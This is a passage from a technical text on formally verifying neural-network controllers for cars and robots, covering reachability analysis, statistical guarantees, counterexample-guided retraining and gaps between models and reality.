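Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, checked the student, a neural network that drives a car behind another car and chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They first proved by computer which actions keep the car safe indefinitely, even if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. They then searched for states where the network chose any other action.

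The network had two layers of 16 neurons and never crashed in 1,000 test episodes in which the front car braked. Statistically, that puts its crash rate under those test conditions below about 0.3%. But in 1.9 hours, the verifier found 11,059 regions containing unsafe choices. Prebet and colleagues ran a simulation from one state in each region, with the front car braking, and 8,713 of the runs ended in a crash. The tests had missed these states because their starting states came from a simulator that rarely produced them.

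Larger systems are still difficult to verify. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives no formal proof for some systems and instead uses gradient search to look for counterexamples or checks simulated trajectories.

The multi-robot policies of Gadipudi and colleagues would be even harder to verify. Each object a robot senses adds eight numbers to the network's input, so two neighbours and one obstacle bring it to about thirty. Two features of the method should help, though. The inputs include the barrier value and the direction to each object, so the constraint is easy to write down. Each robot can also be responsible for its own share of a pair's constraint, so a verifier could examine one robot's network instead of the whole team.

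### Following sets of states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes a set that must contain every state the system can reach in one step. It then repeats this from the new set. If no set overlaps an obstacle, the policy is safe for the number of steps computed.

Suppose the robot at the wall starts with h between 0.2 and 0.3 m. The table compares the true range of h with the range from interval arithmetic, which bounds position and speed separately.

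| Step | True range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 to 0.300 m | 0.200 to 0.300 m |
| 1 | 0.170 to 0.258 m | 0.158 to 0.270 m |
| 9 | 0.032 to 0.062 m | −0.097 to 0.192 m |
| 20 | −0.023 to −0.016 m | −0.547 to 0.507 m |

The true range of positions narrows by 12.5% per step, because a robot further from the wall drives faster and catches up with one that is closer. Interval arithmetic treats distance and speed as independent, so its range widens by 12.5% per step and includes the wall by step 9. It therefore can't prove that the policy is safe, even though it is.

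Better tools keep track of how position and speed are related. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the controller's output with CROWN, a linear method, and following the motion until the next control step with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an added error range. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes CORA, a tool that uses zonotopes, a kind of convex set whose image under a linear map can be computed exactly. CORA can check a network alone or together with the system it controls.

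Cell-by-cell verification is the better choice when the filter has a sound barrier function. It checks each state once, and the result holds for runs of any length. Reachability analysis needs no barrier, but its result covers only the chosen starting set and number of steps, and its errors tend to grow with time.

Reachability analysis is more useful when the barrier argument is too strict. A policy may exceed the residual budget for a step or two without reaching the wall, and reachability analysis can show this by following the motion. It is also more useful for acceleration-controlled robots near round obstacles, where the barrier bound can fail even for a policy with no residual. The engineer can also combine the two methods by following the robot from its possible starting states until it enters a region that a barrier proof covers.

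### A statistical substitute for a proof

When a network is too complex to bound, an engineer can still combine a proof of how much error the controller can tolerate with random tests. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* for a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. They designed a predictive controller that stays safe if its action is wrong by at most 0.0051, about a quarter of a percent of the largest allowed coolant flow. They then trained a network with hidden layers of 2, 50 and 50 neurons to copy the controller from 1.6 million examples.

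The copy was run from 34,980 random starting states, and its action was compared with the original controller's at every step. The difference stayed within the budget throughout 99.87% of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error at 0.87 percentage points with 99% confidence, so at least 99% of starts from the same distribution are safe at that confidence level. The Clopper–Pearson method would give a lower bound of about 99.8% from the same data.

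The guarantee allows some starting states to be unsafe and doesn't identify which ones. But a run that exceeds the budget may still be safe, so the true share of safe starting states is probably higher than the guaranteed share. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer. The resulting network needed 3 ms per action, compared with 0.71 s for the original controller.

Whether this approach works depends largely on the size of the error budget. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an older robust design would have tolerated an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, a limit no trained network could meet. The budget at the wall is much larger, at 11% of the top speed.

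### Turning counterexamples into labels

A failed proof often produces a state where the policy is unsafe, and distillation has a convenient use for it, because the filter can label it. The loop has four steps:

1. The verifier searches the region for a state where the residual exceeds the allowed value.
2. The filter labels that state and some of its neighbours.
3. Training continues from the current weights, with the new labels added to the old ones.
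4. The verifier checks the whole region again, since the update may have made other states worse.

Suppose the engineer wants the wall policy to stay out of the margin. The verifier returns the counterexample h = 0, where the policy drives at 0.1 m/s but the label is zero. If training lowers the policy's speed to 2.5h, the policy satisfies the filter's constraint at every h ≥ 0, and the loop ends. To leave room for small errors, the engineer can compute the labels with a stricter limit, such as 3h − 0.05 m/s, and verify against 3h.

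*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a loop of this kind to train barriers, and stops after a set time if the verifier still finds violations. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a controller together with a function used to prove its stability, each with one hidden layer of 80 neurons. A gradient search finds most of the counterexamples with little computation, and dReal does the final check. The loop produced a proof for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps the worst states in a ranked buffer and gradually enlarges the region in which the controller works.

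The loop may never finish. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* notes that it isn't obvious which points to add, or how many. Li and colleagues add that the resulting networks can be hard to verify even when they are safe. They recommend certified training, which puts the verifier's own bound into the loss:

loss = average over cells of max(−(lower bound on the constraint), 0)

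The loss is zero only when every cell has a proof. Because linear bounds are differentiable, gradient descent can improve the policy and tighten the bounds at the same time. The software splits any cell that remains unproved. For a simulated planar quadrotor, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to a model of the robot. Under the wall policy, the robot comes to rest at h = −0.04 m if it moves exactly as commanded. If a sloping floor adds 0.1 m/s towards the wall, the resting point moves to −0.08 m, and the robot hits the wall before reaching it. A sensor that overestimates the distance to the wall by 4 cm has the same effect.

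The engineer can include such errors in the proof if they have known limits. Li and colleagues treat disturbances as extra inputs and verify every combination of state and disturbance. With a sensor error of up to 3 cm, the largest excess at the wall rises from 0.1375 to 0.2125 m/s, which is still within the budget. But each extra input adds a dimension to split. Camera images are harder still, because there is no simple description of all the images a robot might see at a given distance.

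Prebet and colleagues found several mismatches between their model and the simulator. In the simulator's default setting, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. If a car was moving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car still accelerated. A proof that assumes braking slows the car does not apply here, so the team trained new networks with a different setting. The simulator also produced some crashes that the proof ruled out, in which the car braked fully and still collided. These disappeared when the simulator calculated the motion in smaller time steps.

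Errors in the filter are more dangerous because both the policy and the proof inherit them. Suppose the map places a wall 10 cm too far away. The filter then lets the robot drive up to a point behind the real wall. A policy that copies the filter perfectly has zero residual everywhere, so it passes verification even though it drives the robot into the wall. The same happens if a learned barrier is wrong in one corner of the state space, or if the designer left out a hazard.

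The filter therefore needs its own check before distillation. The method of Vertovec and colleagues can prove that a learned barrier excludes every state the designer marked as unsafe and always leaves an acceptable action. It doesn't check whether the designer marked the right states. To check this, the engineer has to compare the barrier with measurements that don't depend on it, such as the physical distance to the wall.

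### When verification fails

A counterexample shows that the policy violates the condition, but running out of time doesn't. After a timeout, tighter bounds or more splitting may settle the question. If they don't, the engineer can change the claim, the network or the deployment.

Shrinking the region is the easiest option. For example, an engineer could limit the robot's speed and leave faster states out of the proof. But the robot must not be able to leave the smaller region. A proof that covers only h ≥ 0.2 m at the wall would be useless, because the robot soon leaves that region.

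A smaller network is usually easier to verify. Prebet and colleagues chose two layers of 16 neurons because their verifier's running time grows exponentially with network size. The engineer can distil a large policy into a small one with the same method used to distil the filter, but the small one may not be able to copy the large one accurately enough.

Retraining helps most when it changes the states the policy learns from. Prebet and colleagues' first network crashed in 99.6% of episodes with a braking front car, because the front car had rarely braked in training. They then trained the smaller network with frequent emergency braking, and it did not crash in the same kind of test. It still failed verification, as described above, so retraining may have to continue for many rounds.

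The remaining option is to keep a runtime check where there is no proof. The robot can run the policy freely in verified cells and, elsewhere, call the filter only if the residual is too large. Prebet and colleagues added a runtime check to their first network, and its crash rate behind a braking car fell from 99.6% to zero over 1,000 episodes. One version of the check braked whenever the network chose an unsafe action, and another took the network's highest-ranked safe action.

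*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) follows the same principle. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the learned policy, and it uses random tests to estimate how often the system applies the policy's proposals. The system still runs a safety filter during deployment, but it keeps most of the savings in computing time if the filter rarely intervenes.
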